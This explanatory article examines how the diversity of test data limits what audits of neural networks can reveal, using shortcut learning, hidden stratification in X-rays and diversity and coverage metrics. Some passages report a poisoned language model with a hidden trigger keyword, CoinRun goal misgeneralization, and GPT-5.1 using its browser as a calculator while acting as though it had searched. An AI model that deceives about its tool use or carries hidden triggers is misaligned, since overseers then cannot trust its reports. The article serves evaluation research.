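# How the diversity of test data affects the inspection of neural networks

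## What it means to inspect a neural network with test data

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as the name of an animal or the next word. The function contains adjustable numbers called weights, which range from a few hundred in a very small network to billions in a large language model. A training program sets the weights by running the network on many examples, comparing each output with the desired one, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. The trained network implements a relationship between inputs and outputs, which *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls a decision rule.

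Developers design the process that trains a neural network, but they don't write the rules the network learns to follow. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that in almost all cases developers do not understand the resulting mechanisms. To learn what a trained network does, people run it on chosen inputs and study what happens. An audit is a planned inspection of a model's behaviour or internals, meant to find out how it fails and what it has learned. The choice of inputs limits what an audit can find. For example, a network that fails only on unusual photographs will look sound to an auditor who tests it only on ordinary ones.

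### Why the rule cannot be read off the weights

Anyone with a network's file can print its weights, but the rule the network has learned is hard to read from them because training spreads it across them. Early research examined neurons, the network's small computing units, one at a time, in the hope that each would stand for something recognisable. But Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that single neurons respond to several kinds of feature, that larger components of language models do too, and that some representations may extend over many layers. The network may also learn a rule that no person would think to look for. For example, a small network that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) used a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect.

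In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, a large language model from OpenAI, could tell what small networks do from their raw weights. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, repeated the work over three days at the Alan Turing Institute. Astra named the game that a network played in 12 of 12 trials, but did no better than chance when the team shuffled the weights. The team then trained networks on three new games. Astra recovered where objects appear on the board, which a person can also see in a simple heatmap of the first layer, but mostly missed how the games work. In Whac-A-Mole, it mistook the whacking action for one that the player avoids. In 10 of 10 runs, Astra also picked out a small language model that the team had poisoned throughout training, but it never found the trigger, the keyword that makes the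 model write gibberish.

An LLM inspecting a neural network can rely on prior knowledge instead of reading the weights. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, every weight of several image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters. Its arithmetic on the outer layers was accurate. When Ahmed moved the vehicle classes of one network to different output positions, Claude still found which outputs belonged together, but it named the classes in the order of a well-known public dataset and got every pair it interpreted wrong. Most of these results come from single runs on one model.

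Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, separated the effect of reading a network's weights from the effect of running calculations. They trained networks on simulated patients with a type of brain haemorrhage and planted a known relationship in the data, such as a risk of death that climbs once a laboratory value passes a threshold. Without tools, Astra recovered the planted relationship in 12 of 12 runs on networks of 353 weights, but on networks of 3,457 weights it recovered one kind of relationship in only one run of three. With a tool for running calculations, it succeeded in all 39 runs, on networks of up to 38,401 weights. In 12 of those runs the tool returned only the network's predictions and kept the weights hidden, and the results were as good, so for these networks, at least, querying the function on chosen inputs was enough to recover the relationship.

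Small networks whose weights Astra writes itself are an exception. Goworek and colleagues found that two language models could translate such a network back into ordinary code that matched its choice in all 49,189 game states tested. The network's weights encode a program that Astra had planned first, whereas trained networks are not built from such a plan.

### A cow-or-camel classifier

In a thought experiment adapted from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), a network learns to tell cows from camels using photographs in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. The network reduces its training error by labeling green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. Something similar happens with real systems. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) tested a commercial recognition service on photographs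 of cows. The service's top label for a cow in an Alpine pasture was "cow", but its top five labels for a cow by the sea included "water" and "beach" and no animal.

The classifier in the example outputs "cow" for every photograph with grass and "camel" for every photograph with sand. Its users send it four kinds of photographs.

| Photograph | Share of photographs in use | Output |
|---|---|---|
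| Cow on grass | 49% | "cow" (right) |
| Camel on sand | 49% | "camel" (right) |
| Cow on sand | 1% | "camel" (wrong) |
| Camel on grass | 1% | "cow" (wrong) |

A link this strong between animal and background is consistent with how researchers set up the problem. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) formalizes the cows and camels example as a task in which each animal appears against its usual background 95 to 99% of the time.

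The shares in the table are the example's deployment distribution, the mix of inputs that a model receives in actual use. A test set is the collection of inputs used to evaluate the trained network, and its mix may differ from the deployment distribution. Developers commonly split one collection of data at random into a training part and a test part, so both contain the same mix. Data from a different mix is called out-of-distribution.

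A failure is one input on which the output is wrong or unwanted, such as a photograph of a cow on a beach labelled "camel". A failure mode is a group of failures with a common cause. All the wrong answers in the example belong to one failure mode because the same rule about the ground produces them, including those for camels on grass, which look like the opposite mistake. Sorting failures by cause is a separate task, which *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) does for a large public collection of labelled photographs by checking whether a wrong label names something that often appears with the object in the picture. For instance, a model may answer "ski" for a photograph of a ski mask in front of the Alps, though there are no skis in it. For state-of-the-art models, errors of this type made up as much as 15% of the errors on man-made objects.

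A subgroup is a set of inputs that share a property, such as all photographs taken on sand. Auditors often combine properties to define a subgroup. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of misleading correlations in machine learning, pairs each class with each irrelevant attribute. With two animals and two backgrounds, this gives the four rows of the table.

Grass in this example is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the available data but is not what the task is about. Other shortcuts can be much harder to guess. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example by a metal token visible on the scan, and relied heavily on that hospital's rate of pneumonia to make its predictions.

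### Checking outputs and studying activations

An auditor can look for the grass rule in two places, the first of which is the classifier's output. The auditor runs the classifier on photographs, compares its answers with the right ones, and notices the rule if the test set contains enough cows on sand or camels on grass. This requires only the ability to submit inputs and see the outputs, which *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls black-box access.

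The other place to look is inside the network. An activation is the number that a neuron or other internal unit outputs for a given input. Observing activations requires more access, and white-box access, as Casper and colleagues use the term, covers the weights, the activations and the freedom to train the model further. Researchers then try to match internal units with concepts, which are properties that people can name, such as "grass" or "legal text". They run the network on a probe dataset, a set of inputs in which people have usually marked where each concept occurs, and record which units have, for example, high activations when grass is present and low ones when it is absent. If a unit that tracks grass also causes the network to answer "cow", the auditor has found the shortcut, possibly without using any photographs of cows on sand.

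This second approach also depends on the choice of data, because activations arise only when the network runs on some input. If grass and cows always occur together in the probe dataset, a unit that responds to grass and a unit that responds to cows will activate on the same inputs. The approach is also limited to concepts that somebody has labelled. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers have chosen probe datasets almost entirely by whether they have concept labels, and that different datasets produce very different explanations of the same network.

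Researchers disagree about how much the two approaches can establish. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should have at least black-box access, because its results are faithful to how the system behaves in practice. That holds only for the inputs the auditor tried. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, cautions that results on a finite test set do not show for certain which mechanism produced them. Casper and colleagues add that a system may pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning is still biased. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), Lee, Liu and colleagues argue that studying internals should count as evaluation in its own right, provided its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

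Liu and Yang found that access to the weights added nothing beyond what outputs revealed, but this result probably does not carry over to larger systems. Their networks took at most 20 numbers as input, few enough for a program to vary them systematically. Photographs and prompts can vary in vastly more ways, and Casper and colleagues report that black-box methods have been unreliable with such inputs at finding failures that typical test sets miss.

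### Size and diversity

Making a test set bigger does not always make it more informative. Ten thousand frames from one camera pointed at one meadow reveal little more about a classifier than a single photograph of a cow on grass. Forty photographs, ten for each row of the table, would be enough to expose the classifier's flaw. The smaller set is more diverse, meaning that its inputs differ more from one another in features that matter to the task. Most of the difficulty is in knowing which features matter. Ten thousand pictures of cows can vary in breed, weather and camera angle while all the cows stand on the same kind of ground, and an auditor who has not thought about the ground may consider such a set varied.

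Wildlife cameras are fixed in place, so they produce large but narrow collections of images. Beery and colleagues worked with 57,868 images from 20 cameras in the American Southwest. Each camera has nearly the same background in every image, and each movement triggers up to five frames, about a second apart. The researchers trained a classifier on images from ten of the sites. With empty frames excluded, it mislabelled 19.06% of images taken at those same sites on other days and 41.04% of images from nine sites not used in training. The mix of species was similar in both cases, so the researchers do not think it explains the gap. Testing on more images from the ten training sites would have given a more precise estimate of the lower error rate but would not have revealed the higher one.

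Collecting more data from more places helps, but not reliably. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that shortcuts persist even when a dataset grows by some orders of magnitude, because very large datasets still contain systematic links, such as the one between cows and grass. Removing these links requires deliberate effort.

### What variety costs the auditor

Varied test data reveals more about a network but also gives the auditor more to examine. There are more inputs to find, answers to label, subgroups to compare, and explanations for a person to understand.

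Finding relevant inputs is hard because there are too many to try. Casper and colleagues note that evaluators use rules of thumb to decide which inputs are relevant, and that these choices bias their results. In the example, cows on sand make up one photograph in a hundred, so an auditor who wants more than a few must either look through many ordinary pictures or suspect in advance that the background matters.

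Each test input needs a correct answer to compare with the network's output. Experts sorted the wildlife images by hand, and Beery and colleagues say the time this takes severely limits the amount of data and the pace of research. To mark where the animals were, the team hired three to ten online workers per image. Some frames were so dark or blurred that biologists could label them only by flipping through neighbouring frames and following the movement.

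The number of possible subgroups grows quickly with the number of recorded properties. In one experiment, Liu and Yang trained a network on records that understated the deaths of women farmers over 65, who made up about 4% of the simulated patients. One of their search programs looked for the distortion by trying every combination of up to three yes-or-no conditions, with an optional cut-off for age. Nine yes-or-no inputs give 834 such combinations, not counting the age cut-offs. The search was feasible because the patients had only a few properties, all recorded in the data, whereas photographs don't come with a list of properties worth comparing.

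People can take in only a limited amount of explanation. Sparse autoencoders, a technique for splitting activations into separate features, find millions of features in a language model, and Goworek and colleagues note that such methods produce far more than anyone can read. People also seem able to take in only a small number of concepts from a single explanation. Ramaswamy and colleagues showed 125 participants explanations that used named concepts to explain an image classifier's output. Participants recognised 71.7% of the concepts in an image when the explanation had 8 of them and 56.8% when it had 32. Existing methods use hundreds or thousands. Even the short explanations were of doubtful use. People who had them predicted the classifier's output correctly 64.8% of the time, compared with 60.0% for people who had only example images, and individual scores varied by far more than this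 difference.

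## How a narrow test set hides failures

A narrow test set avoids most of these drawbacks, but a flawed network can get a perfect score on it. The cow-or-camel classifier labels photographs with grass "cow" and photographs with sand "camel", whichever animal they show. Its accuracy, the share of photographs it labels correctly, therefore depends on how many photographs of each animal on each background the auditor includes.

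| Test set | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only cows on grass and camels on sand | 100% |
| The mix that users send | 98% |
| All four pairings in equal number | 50% |

Each figure is the average of the classifier's accuracy on the four pairings, weighted by each pairing's share of the test set. The classifier gets every image right in the two usual pairings and every image wrong in the two unusual ones, so only the shares differ between rows. A user who wants to know how often the classifier will be right needs the 98%. The 50% is more useful to an auditor, because a classifier that had learned to recognise the animals would score the same on all three sets.

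### How many inputs it takes to see a failure

Suppose failures make up a share p of the inputs in use, and an auditor draws n inputs at random from the same mix. The chance that the auditor sees no failures is (1 − p)^n. In the example, p is 2%, so that chance is 36% with 50 photographs and just below 5% with 149. The number of inputs needed to keep the chance below 5% is roughly inversely proportional to p. If one input in 10,000 fails, the auditor needs about 30,000 inputs.

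An auditor who has tested n inputs and found no failures can use the same formula to work out how high the failure rate p could plausibly be. Setting (1 − p)^n, the chance of seeing no failures, equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After 1,500 photographs without a mistake, for example, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 500. If the true rate were higher, fewer than 5% of samples of this size would contain no failures.

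This bound applies only to the mix from which the auditor drew the inputs. Suppose the auditor tests 10,000 photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. The classifier makes no mistakes, and the bound puts the failure rate below 0.03%. That is correct for photographs like these, but the classifier fails on 2% of the photographs it gets from users. Testing more of the same photographs would not help, because the failure rate p is zero in the sampled mix, so the chance of missing the failures is 1 for any number of photographs n.

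The draws also have to be independent. The wildlife cameras that Beery and colleagues studied take up to five frames each time something moves, so 1,500 frames may record only 300 separate events. A bound of 3/300, or 1 in 100, would then be safer than 1 in 500.

A language model with very many users can fail many times even if a large test sample contains no failures. A million test conversations without a failure are compatible with a rate of 3 per million, which would mean 3,000 failures in a billion conversations. To get more out of a small sample, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability that the model produces the unwanted behaviour for each query, instead of recording only whether it did so once. The highest of these probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries, and the researchers used this trend to forecast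 failures at up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. The trend comes from the sampled queries, so it may not hold for kinds of query that the sample leaves out.

### Failing inputs that the test set leaves out

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In an early demonstration, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to play it by trial and error. The network, or agent, received a reward only for reaching the coin. In every training level the coin lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and the agent learned to get there reliably. When the researchers then placed the coin at random, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

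Testing with the coin at the right would not have revealed this, no matter how many levels it included. The levels had diverse layouts, because software generated a new one for each, but the coin's position never varied. The agent went after the coin much more often when just 2% of its training levels had randomly placed coins. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the training levels was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

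An agent that runs past the coin may have learned to head for the wall instead, or to run right. Langosco and colleagues tested which by letting the agent pass through the end wall. It kept going in all 114 cases, which favours the second explanation.

Even with the coin in new places, success rates alone could have misled an auditor. In another replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent collected 59.13% of the coins, while a program that only moved and jumped to the right at random collected 55.50%, because many coins lie on the way. The agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava. Without this comparison, an auditor might have concluded that the agent was seeking coins but had trouble with unfamiliar levels. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, also looked at the agent's internal state and found signs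 that it does not represent the coin.

Recent robot-control models fail in much the same way. These models take camera images and a written instruction, and output movements. Developers commonly test them on LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks that closely match the training demonstrations. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, report that one such model, OpenVLA-OFT, completes 97.1% of the LIBERO tasks. It still completes 69.1% without the instructions, because most LIBERO scenes come with a particular task and the model can infer the task from the image. In the one group of tasks where the scene stays fixed and only the instruction changes, success without instructions drops to 10%. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) gives the same explanation in terms of conditional entropy, a measure of how uncertain one thing remains once another is known.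 In LIBERO's training data, the conditional entropy of the instruction given the scene is very low.

Fang and colleagues then gave the models new instructions in the familiar scenes. OpenVLA-OFT carried out the new task in 0.4% of trials and the old training task in 78.6%. For π0.5, another robot-control model, the figures were 13.2% and 60.9%. Some failures could reflect a lack of skill, because the new tasks included objects the models had not been trained on in this training. To check this, the researchers removed the old task's object from one group of scenes and kept the new instructions. The success rate of π0.5 rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, so the old object had been causing it to fail at tasks it could do. The success rate of OpenVLA-OFT rose only from 1.1% to 14.4%, which suggests that it also lacked the skill for many of the new tasks.

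In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a model told to pick up tomato sauce went through the movements for picking up butter. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) changes one thing about the LIBERO tasks at a time and reports that models with success rates above 90% on the original tasks drop to near zero when objects start in different positions or the task changes slightly. Tests of language models can similarly miss a behaviour that depends on a keyword if no test prompt contains that keyword.

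### Failures lost in an average

A test set can hide a failure even when it contains the inputs that cause it. A subgroup that makes up a share w of the test set lowers accuracy by at most w, even if the network gets every member wrong. In the mix of images that users send, cows on sand lowered the classifier's accuracy by one percentage point.

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in X-rays. They call it hidden stratification when a labelled class, such as "lung cancer", contains distinct unlabelled subgroups. Their clearest case is a network for detecting pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, a tube that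 doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then marked which pneumothorax scans in the test set showed a drain, and the team scored the network separately on scans with and without one.

The network's AUC is the probability that it gives a random scan with a pneumothorax a higher score than a random scan without one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The network reached 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. The overall figure mostly reflected the easier cases, because 80% of the pneumothorax scans in the test set showed a drain. Patients with a drain were already receiving treatment. The network therefore did worst on untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis because a pneumothorax can be fatal without treatment.

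The researchers also re-examined a network that detected 98.1% of 643 hip fractures. It found only 91.1% of cervical fractures, which are in the neck of the thigh bone, and 90.0% of subtle ones. By these figures, it missed about 12 fractures, about 7 of them cervical, although cervical fractures made up only 13% of the total. The subtle group had 38 cases, so its lower rate comes from about four misses.

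Both findings depended on a specialist who could name the subgroups. The team also tried automatically clustering scans by the network's activations and looking for clusters with many errors. On the chest X-rays, 17% of the pneumothorax scans in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster, so a person comparing them would have had a good chance of spotting the difference. On X-rays of bones and joints, the method did not separate the known subgroups well.

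Researchers in 2026 still treat hidden stratification as an open problem in medical imaging. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) observes that important failure modes do not always match the categories in developers' patient and scan records. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) adds that splitting results by recorded categories misses subtle differences in the image signal, because clinical records do not capture them. It also points out that clustering by activations can miss subgroups. Training pushes a network to ignore variation that is irrelevant to its labels, so its activations may contain little information about the property that defines a subgroup.

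Averages hide failures in robot tests too, even when the tests are designed to be varied. The *LIBERO-PRO* tests change the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task or the table. *RageVLA* (2026) points out that the robot-control model OpenVLA scores 0.52 overall on these tests but solves none of those with changed positions or tasks.

### Different rules with the same score

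A test set may also fail to show which of several rules a network has learned. For example, one classifier might recognise the animal in a photograph, while another recognises the ground.

| Photograph | Classifier that recognises the animal | Classifier that recognises the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | "cow" | "cow" |
| Camel on sand | "camel" | "camel" |
| Cow on sand | "cow" | "camel" |
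| Camel on grass | "camel" | "cow" |

Suppose one classifier distinguishes cows from camels by the animal's appearance and another by the background. They give the same answers to photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand, so testing them on even a million of these would not reveal the difference. A single photograph of a cow on sand is enough to reveal it, because they label that photograph differently. A real network may combine both features, or mislabel a particular cow because the picture is blurred, so an auditor would want more than one such photograph before drawing a conclusion.

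A test set can distinguish between two rules only if they give different answers on some of its images. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller, so they had fewer white pixels. A network could succeed by using shape, location or the number of white pixels, and test images that followed the same pattern could not show which one it used. When the researchers moved the shapes to other corners, the network's accuracy dropped to chance, which showed that it had learned location. If it had still classified the images correctly, the researchers would have needed to vary the sizes too to tell whether it used shape or pixel count.

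Geirhos and colleagues also give an example from photographs in which one picture, like the cow on sand, shows which of two rules a classifier follows, here shape or texture. Standard image classifiers label a cat with an elephant's skin texture as "elephant", so they rely heavily on texture where people would go by shape.

When several rules fit the training data equally well, small chance differences in training can decide which one a network learns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on held-out data from the same mix as the training data. This is a problem when the networks behave differently on other data.

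They introduce the idea with a simple epidemic model. Early on, infections grow at a rate of about β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference. For example, β = 0.35 with D = 10 and β = 0.75 with D = 2 both give growth of 0.25 a day. In the researchers' simulation, two models fitted the early cases identically but predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart.

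To look for the same effect in neural networks, the team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. On the standard test set, their average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the standard test was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated one.

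The copies had equal scores but often gave different answers. On standard test photographs of 113 kinds of object, pairs of copies disagreed 24.5% of the time. On ObjectNet, which shows the same kinds of object in more varied settings, they disagreed 50.9% of the time. Some of that rise is expected, because the copies make many more mistakes on ObjectNet and have more ways to differ. Still, even on the standard test, an auditor who compared individual answers would have seen a warning that was missing from the scores.

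The pattern also appeared when D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a network that detects diabetic eye disease, again varying only the random starting point of the final stage of training. The versions' scores differed more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Only 287 images came from the new camera, but a statistical test suggested that the small sample did not account for the difference. In another experiment, 100 versions of the language model BERT identified which person a pronoun referred to with accuracies between 96.0% and 96.5%, but some relied much more than others on stereotypes about professions. The correlation between a version's gender associations and the share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

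The random seed still affects newer language models to some degree. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) fine-tuned large language models with different seeds and found considerable variation in both overall scores and answers to individual test items. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word probabilities of separately trained models. Larger models grew more alike late in training, while smaller ones did not. The models agreed more reliably on frequent words than on rare ones. A test made of ordinary text would therefore tend to make such models look more alike than they are.

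Models that answer questions about images also rely on shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) started with errors by OpenAI's GPT-4o and kept those caused by misleading correlations. This gave 124 types, each with one realistic question and ten synthetic variations. The best of 15 models answered 37.1% correctly. Because the questions were based on known mistakes, the score doesn't measure how often users will meet such failures, but it shows that models with very broad training data still have them. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) argues that ordinary pictures make it hard to tell understanding from guesses based on which things usually appear together. It proposes generating pictures of unlikely combinations, similar to the cow on sand.

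### When use is as narrow as the test

A narrow test can be good enough if the classifier will only be used on similar data. Suppose a farm uses the classifier only on its own fields, where cows always stand on grass and camels on sand. The classifier makes no mistakes there, and testing it on photographs of cows on beaches would not help predict next week's results. D'Amour and colleagues describe the standard test on held-out data as a contract about average performance on future data from the same mix. The contract holds if the mix stays the same, the sample is large enough and only the average matters. A more varied test could mislead the farmer, who might reject a useful classifier because it scored 50% on the balanced set.

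Evidence from chatbots suggests that matching the test to actual use helps. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations, had a newer OpenAI model write the next reply, and counted the unwanted ones. They wanted to predict which kinds of misbehaviour would become more or less common after release. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. Among these changes, it was right 92% of the time for disallowed content, such as sexual material, compared with 54% for a set of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The random sample would also have revealed a new failure mode in GPT-5.1 before release. The model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run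 a search.

This only partly supports narrow testing. People use a chatbot for many things, so a random sample of their conversations is varied. Williams and colleagues worry that the usual pre-release tests are too narrow to cover this range of uses. But for GPT-5.4, their method's estimates of how often each kind of misbehaviour would occur were no better overall than assuming the rates hadn't changed since the previous model.

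The inputs a network receives in use also change over time. Williams and colleagues list new applications, world events, new tools and the seasons among the causes. Their estimates were off by an average factor of 1.75 with recent conversations and 2.44 with a public collection from 2023 and 2024. A new camera can also change the inputs, as with the eye scans. The farmer couldn't tell from the farm's test results how the network would handle a cow that wanders onto the sand.

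Even a test set that resembles the data a network will meet in use may have been collected at the wrong stage of a process. D'Amour and colleagues describe a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. Held-out images from the same source contain the same marks, but a lesion has none before a doctor examines it. The chest drains raise the same problem, since a network meant to find untreated cases would see few drains.

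Even when test inputs match those in real use, the test conditions can differ. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would misuse its browser as a calculator in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real environments, and little of it to the choice of conversations.

A sample that mirrors use also contains rare failures only as often as they occur in use, however serious they are. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. By the formula for missed failures, a simulation of one million conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it. They suggest sampling more of the conversations in which misbehaviour is likely, then correcting for the skew when estimating how often it will occur. They add that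 this would not be enough if the failure depends on a new ability that the model has no occasion to use in the old conversations.

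## Measuring diversity, and whether it predicts the failures found

To build a varied test set, an auditor needs a way to measure how varied a set is. This is easy for the cow-or-camel classifier, because the auditor can check which of the four pairings of animal and background are missing. Most networks have no such list, and the auditor may have to choose from a million unlabelled images. Researchers have therefore proposed formulas that score a set of inputs for diversity with a single number. If sets with higher scores reliably revealed more failures, an auditor could compare two collections before paying anyone to label them.

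### Geometric diversity

Comparing images pixel by pixel works badly, since moving a cow slightly to the left changes a great many pixels without changing what the picture shows. Diversity measures usually start by describing each input with a list of numbers called a feature vector. Geometric diversity treats each vector as an arrow from a common starting point and measures how much space the arrows span. If V is the matrix whose rows are the feature vectors, the geometric diversity of the set is

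det(V Vᵀ).

Each entry of V Vᵀ is the dot product of two of the vectors, found by multiplying their matching features and adding the results. The determinant of this matrix is the square of the volume that the vectors span. For two vectors a and b, it is (a·a)(b·b) − (a·b)², the square of the area of the parallelogram they form.

Suppose each photograph has just two features, the amount of grass and the amount of sand. An auditor already has a photograph of a cow on plain grass, represented by the vector (1, 0), and is choosing a second one.

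| Second photograph | Vector | Determinant |
|---|---|---|
| The same photograph again | (1, 0) | 1 × 1 − 1² = 0 |
| Cow on grass with a little sand | (1, 0.1) | 1 × 1.01 − 1² = 0.01 |
| Cow on plain sand | (0, 1) | 1 × 1 − 0² = 1 |

The arrows for the two grassy photographs are nearly parallel, so the area between them is tiny. The arrows for plain grass and plain sand are perpendicular and span a full square. Duplicates give zero because two identical arrows enclose no area. In a larger set, one pair of duplicates makes the score zero, however varied the other inputs are, so an auditor has to remove duplicates before scoring. The score is also zero if the set has more inputs than features, just as three arrows on a flat sheet of paper span no volume.

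The choice of features matters as much as the formula. If the two features were horns and humps, a cow on grass and the same cow on sand would have identical vectors and a diversity of zero. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, took their features from VGG-16, an image classifier already trained on ImageNet. They ran each image through it and recorded 512 activations from a late layer, which can reflect properties such as shapes and colours. They rescaled every feature to between 0 and 1 so that features with large values would not dominate. They used the logarithm of the determinant because the determinant itself can be too large for a computer to store.

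An auditor can calculate the score without labels and without running the network under test or having access to its internals. But the score reflects only the differences that show up in VGG-16's activations.

### Standard deviation and compression distance

A simpler measure uses the standard deviation, which describes how far values typically lie from their average. The auditor calculates it for each feature across the set, then takes the square root of the sum of the squared results. This is quick and works even when the set contains duplicates, but it can give a high score to a set with little variety. For example, if four images with one feature each have the values 0, 0, 1 and 1, the standard deviation is 0.5. If the values are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, it is only about 0.37, although this set has four distinct images and the first has two.

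Normalised compression distance measures how different two inputs are by compressing the files that describe them. Compression programs store repeated patterns only once, so two similar files compressed together take up little more space than one alone. To calculate the distance, take the compressed size of both files together, subtract the smaller of their individual compressed sizes, and divide by the larger. If each file compresses to 100 kilobytes, the distance is 0.05 when the two together compress to 105 kilobytes and 0.95 when they compress to 195. An extended version of the formula covers sets of more than two files.

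Aghababaeyan and colleagues checked whether these measures respond to variety that a person would recognise. They started with 20 sets of 100 images, each set drawn from a single class. They then replaced some of the images with ones from another class, such as swapping deer for trucks, and kept adding classes until each set contained ten in equal numbers. Geometric diversity rose at every step. The standard deviation mostly rose too, but sometimes dipped, for instance when the tenth class was added on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The average compression distance barely changed, staying between 0.9895 and 0.9913, and took about an hour to compute per set. The researchers dropped it from the rest of the study, though they suspect that a different image format, features and compression program might work better.

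This check used large, obvious differences. A measure that distinguishes deer from trucks may still miss a change from grass to sand.

### Neuron coverage

Other measures are based on how the inputs activate the network under test. The idea comes from ordinary software testing, where testers often record how much of a program's code their tests run, because a test cannot reveal a bug in a line that never runs. Neuron coverage, which researchers introduced in 2017 with a tool called DeepXplore, is the share of a network's neurons that at least one input in the test set activates above a threshold. For example, if one photograph activates six of a network's ten neurons, and another activates four of those six plus one more, the two photographs together cover seven neurons, or 70%.

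Neuron coverage is only loosely comparable to code coverage. A line of code either runs or doesn't, whereas almost every input activates almost every neuron to some degree, and the network's behaviour depends on the exact values. In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) ran a digit-reading network on sets of 800 handwritten digits that contained between one and ten of the digit classes. With an activation threshold of zero, the set with a single class already covered 100% of the neurons, so adding the other nine classes could not raise the score.

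A higher threshold makes neuron coverage harder to achieve. There is no obvious value to choose, and the same test set can look thorough or inadequate depending on the choice. When Usman and colleagues ran ResNet20, an image classifier, on the standard CIFAR-10 test images, coverage was 100% at a threshold of 0, 99.16% at 0.5 and 13.99% at 0.75.

Researchers have proposed several stricter versions. Some compare each neuron's activations on the test data with their range on the training data.

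| Measure | What the test set has to do |
|---|---|
| k-multisection coverage | Produce activations in each of k equal sections of a neuron's training range |
| Boundary coverage | Push a neuron above or below its training range |
| Strong activation coverage | Push a neuron above its training range |
| Top-k coverage | Make a neuron one of the k most active in its layer |
| Modified condition/decision coverage | Change one neuron in a layer on its own and thereby change a neuron in the next layer |

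Usman and colleagues tested 14 settings of these measures on their sets of digits. Eleven gave their highest score to the set with all ten classes. The exceptions were neuron coverage with a threshold of zero, which was 100% on every set, and two versions of modified condition/decision coverage, which were 0% on every set. Most coverage measures therefore respond to variety when the difference is as large as one digit versus ten. The network's accuracy stayed between about 96% and 97.5% on all the sets, so it did not distinguish them.

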